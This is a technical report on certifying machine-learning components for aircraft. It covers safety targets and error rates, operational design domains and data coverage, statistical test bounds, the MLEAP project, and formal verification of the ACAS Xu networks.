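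Aircraft makers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of parts rather than demonstrating it in flight. They use fault trees that show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that software has no failure rate in these calculations. Engineers routinely measure how often a learned component is wrong, which they don't do for ordinary software, so they may be tempted to put that error rate straight into the fault tree.

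### Errors that come together

Suppose two detectors have the same test score, each getting 1 per cent of camera frames wrong, and an aircraft using either one comes to harm only if five frames in a row are wrong. The first detector's errors are independent, so the probability that a given five frames are all wrong is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in 10 billion. The second detector's errors share one cause, such as low sun, so all five frames go wrong together and the probability is one in 100.

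The first figure also looks better than it is because it is not an hourly rate. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, and a run of five errors could start at nearly any of them. Even if the errors were independent, there would be about 3.6 harmful runs per million hours, thousands of times more than a one-in-a-billion target allows. If the errors shared a cause, the 360 wrong frames in an average hour could all fall in one 36-second episode.

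Even partial dependence between frames makes an estimate that assumes independence far too low. If each wrong frame gives the next an even chance of being wrong, the probability of five wrong frames in a row is one in 1,600, about six million times the estimate for independent frames. The dependence may be stronger still, because a frozen network that fails on one frame will often fail on the nearly identical next one.

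Testers should therefore count the events that matter for safety. The imagined pad detector that failed throughout one approach because of sun glare then had one failure in 100 trials. Even 100 approaches without a failure would only show, by the 3/*n* rule, that the detector fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of approaches.

### From a safety target to a requirement on the model

Pai works in the other direction, starting from the safety target and deriving the error rate a model may have. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. A network checks each camera image for the sign, and simple code raises the alert if the network reports the sign in enough images.

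Pai starts with the safety assessment, which classes a malfunction of the alert as a minor failure because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves. Such a malfunction is allowed at most once per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree assigns part of this allowed rate to missed signs. After accounting for the number of signs an aircraft encounters, the system may miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

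The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images before it is too late to stop. The code confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 contain a detection, so the system fails if seven or more are misses. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *i* misses is

C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

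where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are misses. Adding this up for seven to 12 misses gives the probability of failure. It reaches the limit of two in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. An earlier analysis of the same system had used a cruder formula and allowed 0.19.

The last step is to calculate the size of the test. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Under a standard inequality, that requires 26,393 independent samples.

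Pai acknowledges that the formula's weak point is its assumption of independence between images. Successive images from a taxiing aircraft resemble each other, so the formula may be used to set requirements but not to verify that the system meets them. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, but this is true only if the model's independence assumption holds. A detector could miss 10 per cent of images by missing every image of one sign in ten. It would then meet the requirement of 0.1 per image, but its failure rate over whole encounters would be 500 times the safety target. The aircraft's safety depends on the requirement for whole encounters, and testing that directly would take about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a failure.

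That is feasible for a minor failure. For more serious ones, the formula makes the requirement look dangerously easy to meet. If the system could miss only one sign in 10 million, a limit 2,000 times stricter, the formula would still let the network miss nearly 4 per cent of images. Almost all the extra safety would come from assuming that misses are independent.

Pai also assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles the sign, and leaves out false alarms. Pai acknowledges that these simplifications make the requirements too lenient. Still, an air taxi company could follow the same steps for a landing camera, and it would then have to state how many lost frames are acceptable. The figures of six, 12 and 0.1 apply only to this taxiing aircraft.

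### Starting with low-risk aircraft

If the strictest targets are out of reach, companies could begin where failures do less harm, as the FAA prefers. The FAA calls the range of acceptable risk the "safety continuum", with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and experimental aircraft and small drones at the other. Companies would move toward the strict end as experience grows. The FAA also argues that heavy demands at the start would keep companies from gaining the experience regulators need to write good rules.

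The FAA thinks its "crawl-walk-run" approach has worked for drones. Under this approach, described in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), small early operations supplied data for later rules. The next stage, BEYOND Phase 2, will examine drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA also agreed in June 2026 to use more operational data in rulemaking.

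Many lessons do carry over to flights that demand more evidence. Engineers learn how to write requirements for data and which tests find faults, and reviewers learn what to ask for. The Collins cruise-level function gave the FAA practice in agreeing on evidence for a neural network. Engineers can also learn from failures. If low sun blinds a drone's detector, an air taxi maker has good reason to test its own detector in low sun, even with a different camera.

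A record without failures is much harder to reuse. Three million drone flight hours without a failure support a failure rate of one in a million per hour. That is 1,000 times higher than the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure on an air taxi, even if the drone and the air taxi flew in identical conditions.

Safe flight hours over farmland don't show that a drone's detector will work well enough in busier airspace, partly because the low-risk setting rarely tests it. Flights over farmland are safe largely because dangerous situations hardly ever arise there. Suppose a drone meets a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 hours. A million hours then provide only 100 tests of the detector. Even if it catches all 100 aircraft, the 3/*n* rule still allows a miss rate of up to 3 per cent. In airspace with an encounter every ten hours, that could mean a miss about every 330 hours.

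EASA is cautious about applying safety evidence from one kind of operation to another, even between drones. Operators who apply under SORA get no automatic credit for the safety record of the many drones in the "open" category, which covers the simplest flights, because the operations they propose are different and carry more risk.

Moving up the assurance levels presents a similar difficulty. A neural network can pass at level D only because the objectives it cannot meet begin at level C. Neither passing at level D nor flying more at that level addresses the hardest problem, which is how to meet those objectives.

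The FAA argues that experience on small aircraft can "inform" what regulators do elsewhere. This argument holds up for developing methods, which is mostly how the FAA presents it. But low-risk flights would not add up to proof for other aircraft unless companies planned them for that purpose. For example, an air taxi maker could mount its own camera and frozen detector on a drone and fly approaches to the pads it intends to use. Those approaches would be evidence about the air taxi's detector to the extent that the drone matched the air taxi's speed, vibration and descent path. If the detector completed 3,000 approaches without losing the pad, that would put the rate of loss below one in 1,000 approaches. That might be enough for an aid that the pilot can ignore, but not for a system that lands the aircraft by itself.

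## Describing operating conditions and gathering data that cover them

An air taxi maker that tests its landing camera on a drone has to show that the drone's approaches resemble the air taxi's. It therefore needs a written description of the conditions in which the camera's detector is supposed to work, detailed enough to compare with the test flights. The same description guides the collection of training data, so any condition it omits may be missing from the data too.

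### Two descriptions and a clash of terms

EASA asks for two descriptions of operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) sets out the conditions under which the whole system is designed to work. The operational design domain (ODD) describes them in more detail for the machine-learning component, with ranges and distributions. An air taxi's OD might allow landings in daylight with visibility above 1,500 metres. The ODD of its pad detector would have to translate these conditions into properties that affect images, such as the sun's height and direction, contrast, blur and the width of the pad in pixels. Aircraft makers already record operating conditions, but according to EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, they do so less formally than machine-learning components require and in too little detail for choosing data.

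The term ODD comes from the car industry, where it means the operating conditions of the whole vehicle, which is roughly what EASA calls the OD. An engineer who brings a finished "ODD" from a self-driving project has therefore probably written an OD, and still has to work out the data ranges and distributions.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the trained model its own ODD inside the component's. In the paper's example, a component used during takeoff has to work at airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level. Engineers have too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above and have to handle lower airports by other means. An ODD can also be wider than the OD, because training on a broader range of data can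 make a model more stable.

Kaakai and colleagues doubt that aviation can simply adopt the car industry's guidance. Aviation regulators work differently and demand stricter assurance, and any new standard has to fit existing regulations and engineering practices. Engineers have still borrowed the car industry's format for describing operating conditions. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, are adapting OpenODD, a car industry standard for writing ODDs that software can read, to air mobility. They plan to use it to generate test scenarios inside the ODD and at its edges, with simulated rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. In the car industry too, it remains unclear whether the data sets used to train and test self-driving cars adequately represent real driving conditions, according to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive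 Data Evaluation*.

### From a concept of operations to a table

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), shows how to produce both descriptions. Its example is PYCASX, whose neural networks compress large tables of advice to pilots on when to climb, descend or turn to avoid a collision.

The team starts with a concept of operations, a plain-language account of who will use the system and how. It covers the current system, the reasons for changing it, the new system and the division of tasks between people and machine. It also includes step-by-step scenarios, some in conditions the system was not designed for. With PYCASX, the pilot hears the advice, decides whether it is safe to follow and flies the manoeuvre.

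From this account the team writes the OD as a table, using a layout adapted from a car industry standard. The rows fall under three headings: scenery (anything fixed in place), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft and everything else that moves). The team marks each row "include" or "exclude", and operators must not use the system in an excluded condition. The team assumes that any condition missing from the table has no effect on the system, and must check that assumption.

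Next, the team breaks the system down into functions and marks the ones that use machine learning. In PYCASX, these are the functions that choose the advice. One component handles vertical manoeuvres and another handles turns, so each needs its own ODD.

To write an ODD, the team checks each row of the OD for conditions that affect the component and converts those conditions into quantities the component uses. The vertical component depends on the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not on their absolute altitudes. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute, together they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the component looks ahead, which sets the range for the altitude difference.

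| Condition | OD of PYCASX | ODD of the vertical component |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference of up to 10,000 ft either way |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | Up to 5,000 ft/min either way | Same |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 s |
| Type of other aircraft | Aeroplanes | Aeroplanes |
| Structures and terrain | Excluded | Left to other systems |
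| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 s |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

Two more columns record each quantity's source, such as a sensor, and its expected distribution. Experts then review the table for errors and omissions.

The reaction time of zero is a simplification from earlier research. Taken literally, it excludes every human pilot, so a company would have to correct it before relying on the table. A reviewer can find the assumption much more easily in the table than in the training data.

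The distribution column is a more serious weakness. The DLR team filled it in only for quantities that never vary and left the rest until after data collection. But the ODD is supposed to determine which data to collect. If engineers copy the distributions from the data they have, those data will always appear to match the ODD. The expected distributions should come from an independent source, such as radar records or the operator's planned routes.

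The table also cannot express conditions that depend on each other, which EASA expects an OD to take into account. For example, an operator might accept lower visibility by day than by night, but a table with one range per row would allow the lower visibility at night as well.

Even so, the DLR table improves on an earlier one from EASA's MLEAP research project, which described a similar collision-avoidance system with six ranges. The DLR table lists 16 attributes for the horizontal component, and one of the additions is the type of aircraft. Without it, data on helicopters, which manoeuvre differently, could end up in a data set meant for aeroplanes.

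### Counting the combinations

Components often fail because several conditions occur together. The imagined pad detector failed because of glare that occurred only when the sun was low, the pad was wet and the aircraft approached towards the sun. Suppose the team describes its pictures with ten parameters and divides each parameter into five ranges, or bins, which gives 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. A set of 30,000 pictures could cover at most about 0.3 per cent of them, even if no two pictures shared a combination.

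An easier goal is to cover every pair of values, such as "low sun" with "wet pad". Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each picture covers 45 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen pictures would be enough. But the team could cover every pair and still miss the glare, because it occurs only when three conditions combine. There are 15,000 combinations of three values to cover.

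An eleventh parameter raises the number of value pairs by only 250, to 1,375, but multiplies the number of full combinations by five, to 48,828,125.

EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not define that level. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict rule under which every combination of operating conditions that could matter for safety must contain at least one test. To keep the number of combinations manageable, the method first removes those that are impossible or harmless.

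They tried this on VerticalCAS, a research system that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice. Each situation combines the altitude difference (100 bins), the vertical rates of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (nine values). This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

The researchers then disregarded the previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which left 192,000 combinations. Next, they used the fact that an aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can change its altitude by only about 53 feet each second. They define a near-collision as coming within 100 feet vertically, so with ten seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the altitude difference is below about 633 feet. In general, the limit with *t* seconds left is

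100 + 53.3 × *t* feet, up to a maximum of 1,500 feet

and it reaches the maximum at about 26 seconds. The researchers removed everything above this limit, along with situations in which the aircraft were already moving apart. That left 76,416 combinations.

The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The simulations weren't designed for coverage, so the low figure doesn't count against VerticalCAS, but it shows that a large data set can have low coverage. Before the last cuts, the data had covered 6,455 combinations, with an average of about 300 rows in each, while most of the other combinations had none. The program also lists the empty combinations, so engineers can run new simulations to fill them.

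Stefani and colleagues overstate their method when they write that it keeps every combination relevant to safety. The first step removed 99.7 per cent of the 55 million combinations by ruling out other aircraft that climb or descend, even though real aircraft do both. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is also doubtful, because bad advice could turn them back towards each other, and a test should look for that kind of error.

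The researchers acknowledge that full coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. One test of a combination of operating conditions shows only that the combination was tried. The component may have given wrong advice in that test, or it may give wrong advice at a slightly different value in the same bin.

### What a city adds

PYCASX is designed for high-altitude flight, and its OD shows how much an engineer would have to add for a city.

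| Assumption in PYCASX's OD | Situation over a city |
|---|---|
| No structures or terrain | Buildings, cranes and masts close to the flight path |
| No adverse weather | Gusts around tall buildings, even on a fine day |
| Satellite positioning available | Buildings can block and reflect the signals |
| Other aircraft are aeroplanes that broadcast their position | Helicopters, drones and birds, some without a broadcast |
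| At most 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile | Possibly several aircraft near one landing pad |

The density in the last row is about one aircraft over an area the size of Manhattan. Engineers could keep the DLR framework's steps and headings for an air taxi, but they would have to rewrite most of the rows.

The description for a landing camera would need similar additions. Around a runway, the ground is mostly flat and clear, and the markings follow a standard. An open field may have little near the pad except grass. In a city, the shadows of buildings move across the pad during the day, windows reflect the sun, and lit signs make the pad's lights harder to pick out at night. Painted rooftops and car parks may resemble a pad, and people may walk close to the real one.

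These additions reduce the share of combinations that the old data covers. Suppose a team had covered all 9,765,625 combinations over open fields, then added a parameter for surrounding buildings with five bins, from "none" to "towers on all sides". All the old pictures belong in the "none" bin, so coverage falls from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. With three such parameters, it falls to 0.8 per cent. The old pictures are still good evidence of how the detector performs over open fields, but they provide no evidence of how it performs near towers.

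Forgetting to add the new parameter would be worse, because the team's calculated coverage would stay at 100 per cent. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that look valid only because the ODD lacks a parameter. In their example, engineers describe takeoff conditions by altitude and speed alone, and all their training data come from places with similar air temperatures. In warmer air, the same altitude and speed readings can belong to a different situation. Both are within their permitted ranges, but the model gives an answer suited to another speed.

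Unanticipated conditions are difficult to detect in flight because monitoring software can check only the parameters that engineers have listed. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover missing parameters through testing, expert reviews of the ODD, or records of aircraft in service. For flights over a city, the reviewers should probably include helicopter pilots who already fly there.

The categories in their paper also help a team plan its tests and check its data. An edge case has one parameter at the limit of its range, and a corner case usually has several. Some corner cases cannot occur, so testing them would waste effort. For example, an aircraft cannot be at a standstill before takeoff at 15,000 feet because, as Kaakai and colleagues note, no airport has a runway that high. An "inlier" is a point that an error has moved into the valid range, such as an altitude of 20,000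 feet recorded as 2,000. It looks normal, so the best defence is to compare it with an independent measurement.

### What a test set can guarantee

The detector's true error rate in operation may be higher than its error rate on the test set. EASA's interest in putting a limit on the difference goes back to its two joint projects with Daedalean. The first, which ended in March 2020, studied how well neural networks generalise and what that requires of the data, with a visual landing system as its example. The second ran until May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft. It examined how to preserve the performance guarantees when engineers move a model from the development computer to the aircraft (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*).

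The simplest limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory. If a team tests a finished model on *n* independent samples, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by *m* or more is at most

e^(−2 × *n* × *m*²)

To be 99.9 per cent confident, the team sets this expression to 0.001 and solves for the margin, which gives *m* = √(6.91 / (2*n*)).

| Independent test samples | Margin at 99.9% confidence |
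|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| 345 million | 0.01 percentage points |

A detector that is wrong on 1 per cent of 10,000 samples therefore has a true error rate below about 2.9 per cent. Making the margin between the measured error rate and this upper limit ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. The formula does not involve the size or design of the network, so engineers can apply it to a small altitude adviser or a large image model.

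Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. If a model makes no errors in testing, the 3/*n* rule for failure-free hours is more exact. At 99.9 per cent confidence the 3 becomes about 6.9, so 69,000 error-free samples put the true error rate below 0.01 per cent, compared with the 345 million samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires. But few camera detectors can process 69,000 varied pictures without an error.

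Pictures from a video are rarely independent. If the team cautiously treats each of the imagined detector's 100 approaches as one sample, the margin is 18.6 points. If it treated all 30,000 pictures as independent, it would calculate a margin of about 1.1 points.

The model must also be final before the test. If a team tries 20 models on the same 10,000 samples and keeps the best, it may have picked one that scored well by luck. If the team reports all 20 attempts, it can correct for this by widening the margin slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2 points. There is no such simple correction if the team keeps adjusting the model in response to the test results. Cima and colleagues accept testing several models on one test set but warn that careless use can invalidate the guarantee.

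### When the conditions change after the test

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the test samples come from the same distribution as the operating conditions. The effect of a change in distribution depends on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

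A frozen detector's error rate is the probability of meeting a picture from the set it gets wrong. The total variation distance between two distributions of pictures is the most that the probability of any set can differ between them, so the error rate cannot differ by more than that distance.

In the worst case, the error rate rises by that full amount. Suppose 2 per cent of a team's test pictures show dusk, but an air taxi operator plans to make 30 per cent of its landings at dusk. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.28. A detector that fails on every dusk picture and no others would be wrong 2 per cent of the time in the test and 30 per cent in service.

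If the new pictures are unlike any in the test, the distance is 1 and the upper bound on the error rate is 100 per cent. The detector might still work well, but the old test no longer guarantees anything about its performance on these pictures.

The distance between two distributions of pictures is also practically impossible to measure. Engineers can calculate the distance for a single parameter, such as the time of day, but the distance between the picture distributions is always at least as large. A close match on every parameter in the ODD therefore doesn't show that the picture distributions match.

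If only the mix of known conditions changes, the team can adjust its estimate. Suppose the detector is wrong on 1 per cent of daytime pictures and 5 per cent of dusk pictures. Its overall error rate would be 1.08 per cent if 2 per cent of the pictures were taken at dusk, and 2.2 per cent if 30 per cent were. The team needs to know the new proportions to make this adjustment, which is a practical reason to fill in the distribution column of the ODD.

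The test set also needs enough pictures of each condition. If 2 per cent of a 10,000-picture set shows dusk, the dusk error rate rests on only 200 pictures and has a margin of 13 points. Adding more dusk pictures would make the set more complete but less representative of the original operation. The team can correct for this by reporting results for each condition and weighting them by how often each occurs.

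That calculation fails when the detector's performance within a condition changes. Dusk over a city, with lit windows and long shadows, may be harder for the detector than dusk over a field. Reweighting the field pictures can't show this, so the team has to collect dusk pictures in the city. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to those pictures, and 10,000 new independent samples would again give a margin of 1.9 points.

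### What the MLEAP project found

EASA set up MLEAP, short for Machine Learning Application Approval, to find practical ways of meeting these demands. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project with European Union funding. They studied the completeness and representativeness of data, generalisation, and robustness, which is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs are disturbed or unusual. The MLEAP Consortium published its *MLEAP Final report* in May 2024.

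The project worked on three applications:

- **Air traffic speech.** A model writes down controllers' spoken instructions despite noise, fast speech and accents, including French and Chinese ones. The target was to get no more than 10 per cent of words wrong.
- **Damage inspection.** A model finds dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy.
- **Drone collision avoidance.** A network replaces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The target was to reproduce the tables completely.

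Only the third target has an exact answer to check against. The speech target allows an average of one wrong word in a ten-word instruction, and an error matters far more in an altitude than in a greeting. The consortium warned more generally that technical scores may not reflect what a system needs, and that a team whose system is 95 per cent accurate still has to find out how the errors in the other 5 per cent are distributed.

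The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. It put the usable methods into a selection grid and tested them in stages, first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones for similar tasks, and finally on the aviation applications. Some methods came from academic papers and others were commercial tools.

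The methods produced useful results for tables of numbers and pictures, but not for numerical representations of speech. No method measured even a few of the influencing factors separately, and all needed experts to interpret their results. The consortium concluded that no single method suited every type of data, and that none was enough by itself for even one problem.

Nobody can measure exactly how complete a data set is without knowing everything it ought to contain. The consortium's approach was for engineers to use the ODD to decide what to collect, then study the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. This seems sensible, but it leaves enough to judgement that two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same data.

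The collision-avoidance data also contained far more examples of some cases than of others. The consortium tried two remedies, but neither clearly improved generalisation, though they might make the model more stable.

The consortium compared three kinds of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical tests are the easiest to set up, but they can sample only a small part of the possible inputs. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, give stronger results but usually only for small regions around particular inputs. Field trials and expert judgement depend on a working system and give less confidence, so the consortium would consider them for less critical uses. It recommended combining the methods.

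The project ended with a six-step development procedure that puts the W-shaped process into practice. A team returns to the data if the results fall short, and the last step is to repeat the checks whenever the system's requirements change. If a detector moves from airfields to rooftops, for example, the team can follow the same procedure but has to run the checks on the new application.

### Whether theoretical bounds help certification

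Hoeffding's inequality requires test data that the team has kept aside. Researchers have also developed generalisation bounds that use the training data instead. These put an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate in training and its true error rate. EASA's guidance includes an objective on generalisation bounds, but engineers disagree about how much the theoretical ones contribute to certification.

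Such a bound has to allow for the flexibility of the model, because a network with enough weights can memorise its training examples. One simple version counts how many different networks the training could have produced. If the weights take up *b* bits of memory in total, there are 2^*b* possible networks, and with 99.9 per cent confidence the gap is at most

√((0.69 × *b* + 6.91) / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of independent training samples. Take a small network with 10,000 weights of eight bits each, trained on 10 million samples. Its bound is about 5 percentage points. A camera network with 10 million such weights and the same amount of data has a bound of about 167 points, which is useless because an error rate can never exceed 100 per cent.

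MLEAP tested a selection of more refined bounds. The consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the results were inconclusive for deep networks, the large, many-layered ones that engineers use on images and speech. It also warned that engineers misunderstand some measures of complexity based on the size of the weights, because a worse value on those measures can go with better generalisation.

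Supporters of these bounds can point to the results for moderately sized networks. Collision-avoidance networks can be fairly small, and engineers can produce as much training data as they like from the original tables. A precise bound gives engineers another reason to believe the test results. Bounds may also help a team compare models before it uses up its test set.

Generalisation theory so far offers little help with neural networks that process camera images, which is where aviation needs it most. EASA recognises that some of the methods are immature. It considers generalisation bounds for unsupervised learning even less developed than those for supervised learning, and gives this as one reason for initially accepting unsupervised components only at level D.

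For a trained neural network that processes camera images, a good test set is more useful than theoretical bounds. With 10,000 independent samples, a company gets a margin of 1.9 points regardless of the network's size. Independent approaches to landing pads are expensive to collect, but the theoretical bounds also assume independent data and require far more of it for a large network.

The consortium considers theoretical bounds insufficient and recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and a close study of errors. Another suggestion is conformal prediction, in which a model gives a range of answers instead of one. A pad detector might report an area that should contain the pad's centre, and engineers would use separate data to make the area large enough to do so in, say, 99 per cent of cases.

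In its standard form, that percentage also holds only while conditions match those in the data. A company that moves its detector from airfields to rooftops would therefore gain more from recording a few thousand approaches to rooftop pads than from calculating a tighter bound from its airfield data.

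## Proving properties of neural networks

A test set, however large, leaves gaps between its samples. For some networks, engineers can prove that a requirement holds for every input in a given range. The best-studied example is the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs each. Such proofs are much harder for networks that process camera images.

### From a sentence to a search

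One requirement might be "if the intruder is far away, do not advise a strong turn", where the intruder is the other aircraft. A computer can check this only if both halves are expressed as numbers. "Far away" becomes a region of inputs, such as a distance of 8 to 10 kilometres combined with any closing speed up to 400 metres per second. "Do not advise a strong turn" becomes a condition on the output, such as a turn score below 5.

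A program called a solver then searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample, which they can check by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either. Even with a proof, someone still has to decide whether 8 kilometres is the right meaning of "far away".

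### A proof by hand

Many of these networks are built from ReLU (rectified linear) units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Here is a made-up network with two inputs, the distance *d* in kilometres and the closing speed *s* in hundreds of metres per second:

- first unit = max(0, 2*s* − *d* + 4)
- second unit = max(0, *d* − *s* − 6)
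- turn score = first unit + second unit

The system advises a strong turn if the score reaches 5. The task is to prove that this never happens when *d* is between 8 and 10 and *s* is between 0 and 4.

The simplest method, interval bounds, finds the largest value of each unit separately. Both units have a maximum of 4, the first at *s* = 4 and *d* = 8 and the second at *s* = 0 and *d* = 10, so the score can't exceed 8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the score stays within 5. Interval bounds ignore the fact that the units can't both reach 4 together, because the first needs a fast, near intruder and the second needs a slow, distant one.

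Case splitting divides the problem according to whether each unit is on (passing its total along) or off (giving zero). With two units there are four cases, and in each one the score is a simple formula.

| First unit | Second unit | Score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | *s* − 2 | 2 |
| On | Off | 2*s* − *d* + 4 | 4 |
| Off | On | *d* − *s* − 6 | 4 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The score never exceeds 4, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the requirement had been a score below 3, the second row would have been a counterexample, because *d* = 8 and *s* = 4 give a score of 4.

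A solver can also split the inputs. Cutting the speed range at 2, 3 and 3.5 makes four pieces, and interval bounds give limits of 4, 4, 4 and 4.5 on them, all below 5. This works well with a handful of inputs, but halving each of 20 inputs once makes about a million pieces. Splitting the units has the same problem. A network with 300 units has 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90, so a practical solver has to avoid nearly all of the splits.

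### ACAS Xu and its networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. It can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict, or advise a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its developers calculated the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics.

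As a possible replacement, developers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

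Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for neural networks, which also respond to every input between those simulated, and set out to prove properties of the networks.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It temporarily lets units break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each unit, which often shows that a unit must be on, or must be off, throughout the region. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve all the others.

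They wrote ten properties, six of which appear here.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
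| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex ran 171 checks across all ten properties. It proved the property in 130 checks, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing.

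The counterexample to the last property in the table was an input on which the network contradicted the original table. It confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row arose instead because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may go on advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, which meant that the property was wrong and the solver had exposed a validation error.

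They also tested robustness by checking whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. Proofs took much longer for larger changes. Around one input, a proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Solvers in 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for these solvers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu problem now has 186 checks, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. Three of the 13 tools settled every check within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. These included the strong-turn property that Reluplex had failed to settle. One of the three tools, PyRAT, took one to three seconds for each of the first few dozen checks. Faster hardware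 explains some of the improvement, since most of the tools now run on graphics processors.

Better mathematics explains much of the rest. The leading tools use linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals because they remember how each unit depends on the inputs. In the made-up network, the total inside the first unit runs from −6 to 4, so the unit's output always lies on or below the straight line 0.4 × (total + 6). The total inside the second unit runs from −2 to 4, which gives the line ⅔ × (total + 2). Adding the two lines gives an upper limit on the score:

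(2*s* + 4*d* + 20) / 15

Its largest value in the region is about 4.53, at *s* = 4 and *d* = 10. This is below 5, so the proof is complete without any splits. When the limit is too high, the solver splits a unit or an input range and calculates new lines for each part. This method is called branch and bound.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main competition, or 94 per cent. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

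Some very large networks can now be verified. One image classifier in the competition has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which concern small changes to pixels. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings, and seven tools settled all 62 checks on these. Some of the properties, like those of ACAS Xu, require the output to stay within a given range when the inputs do.

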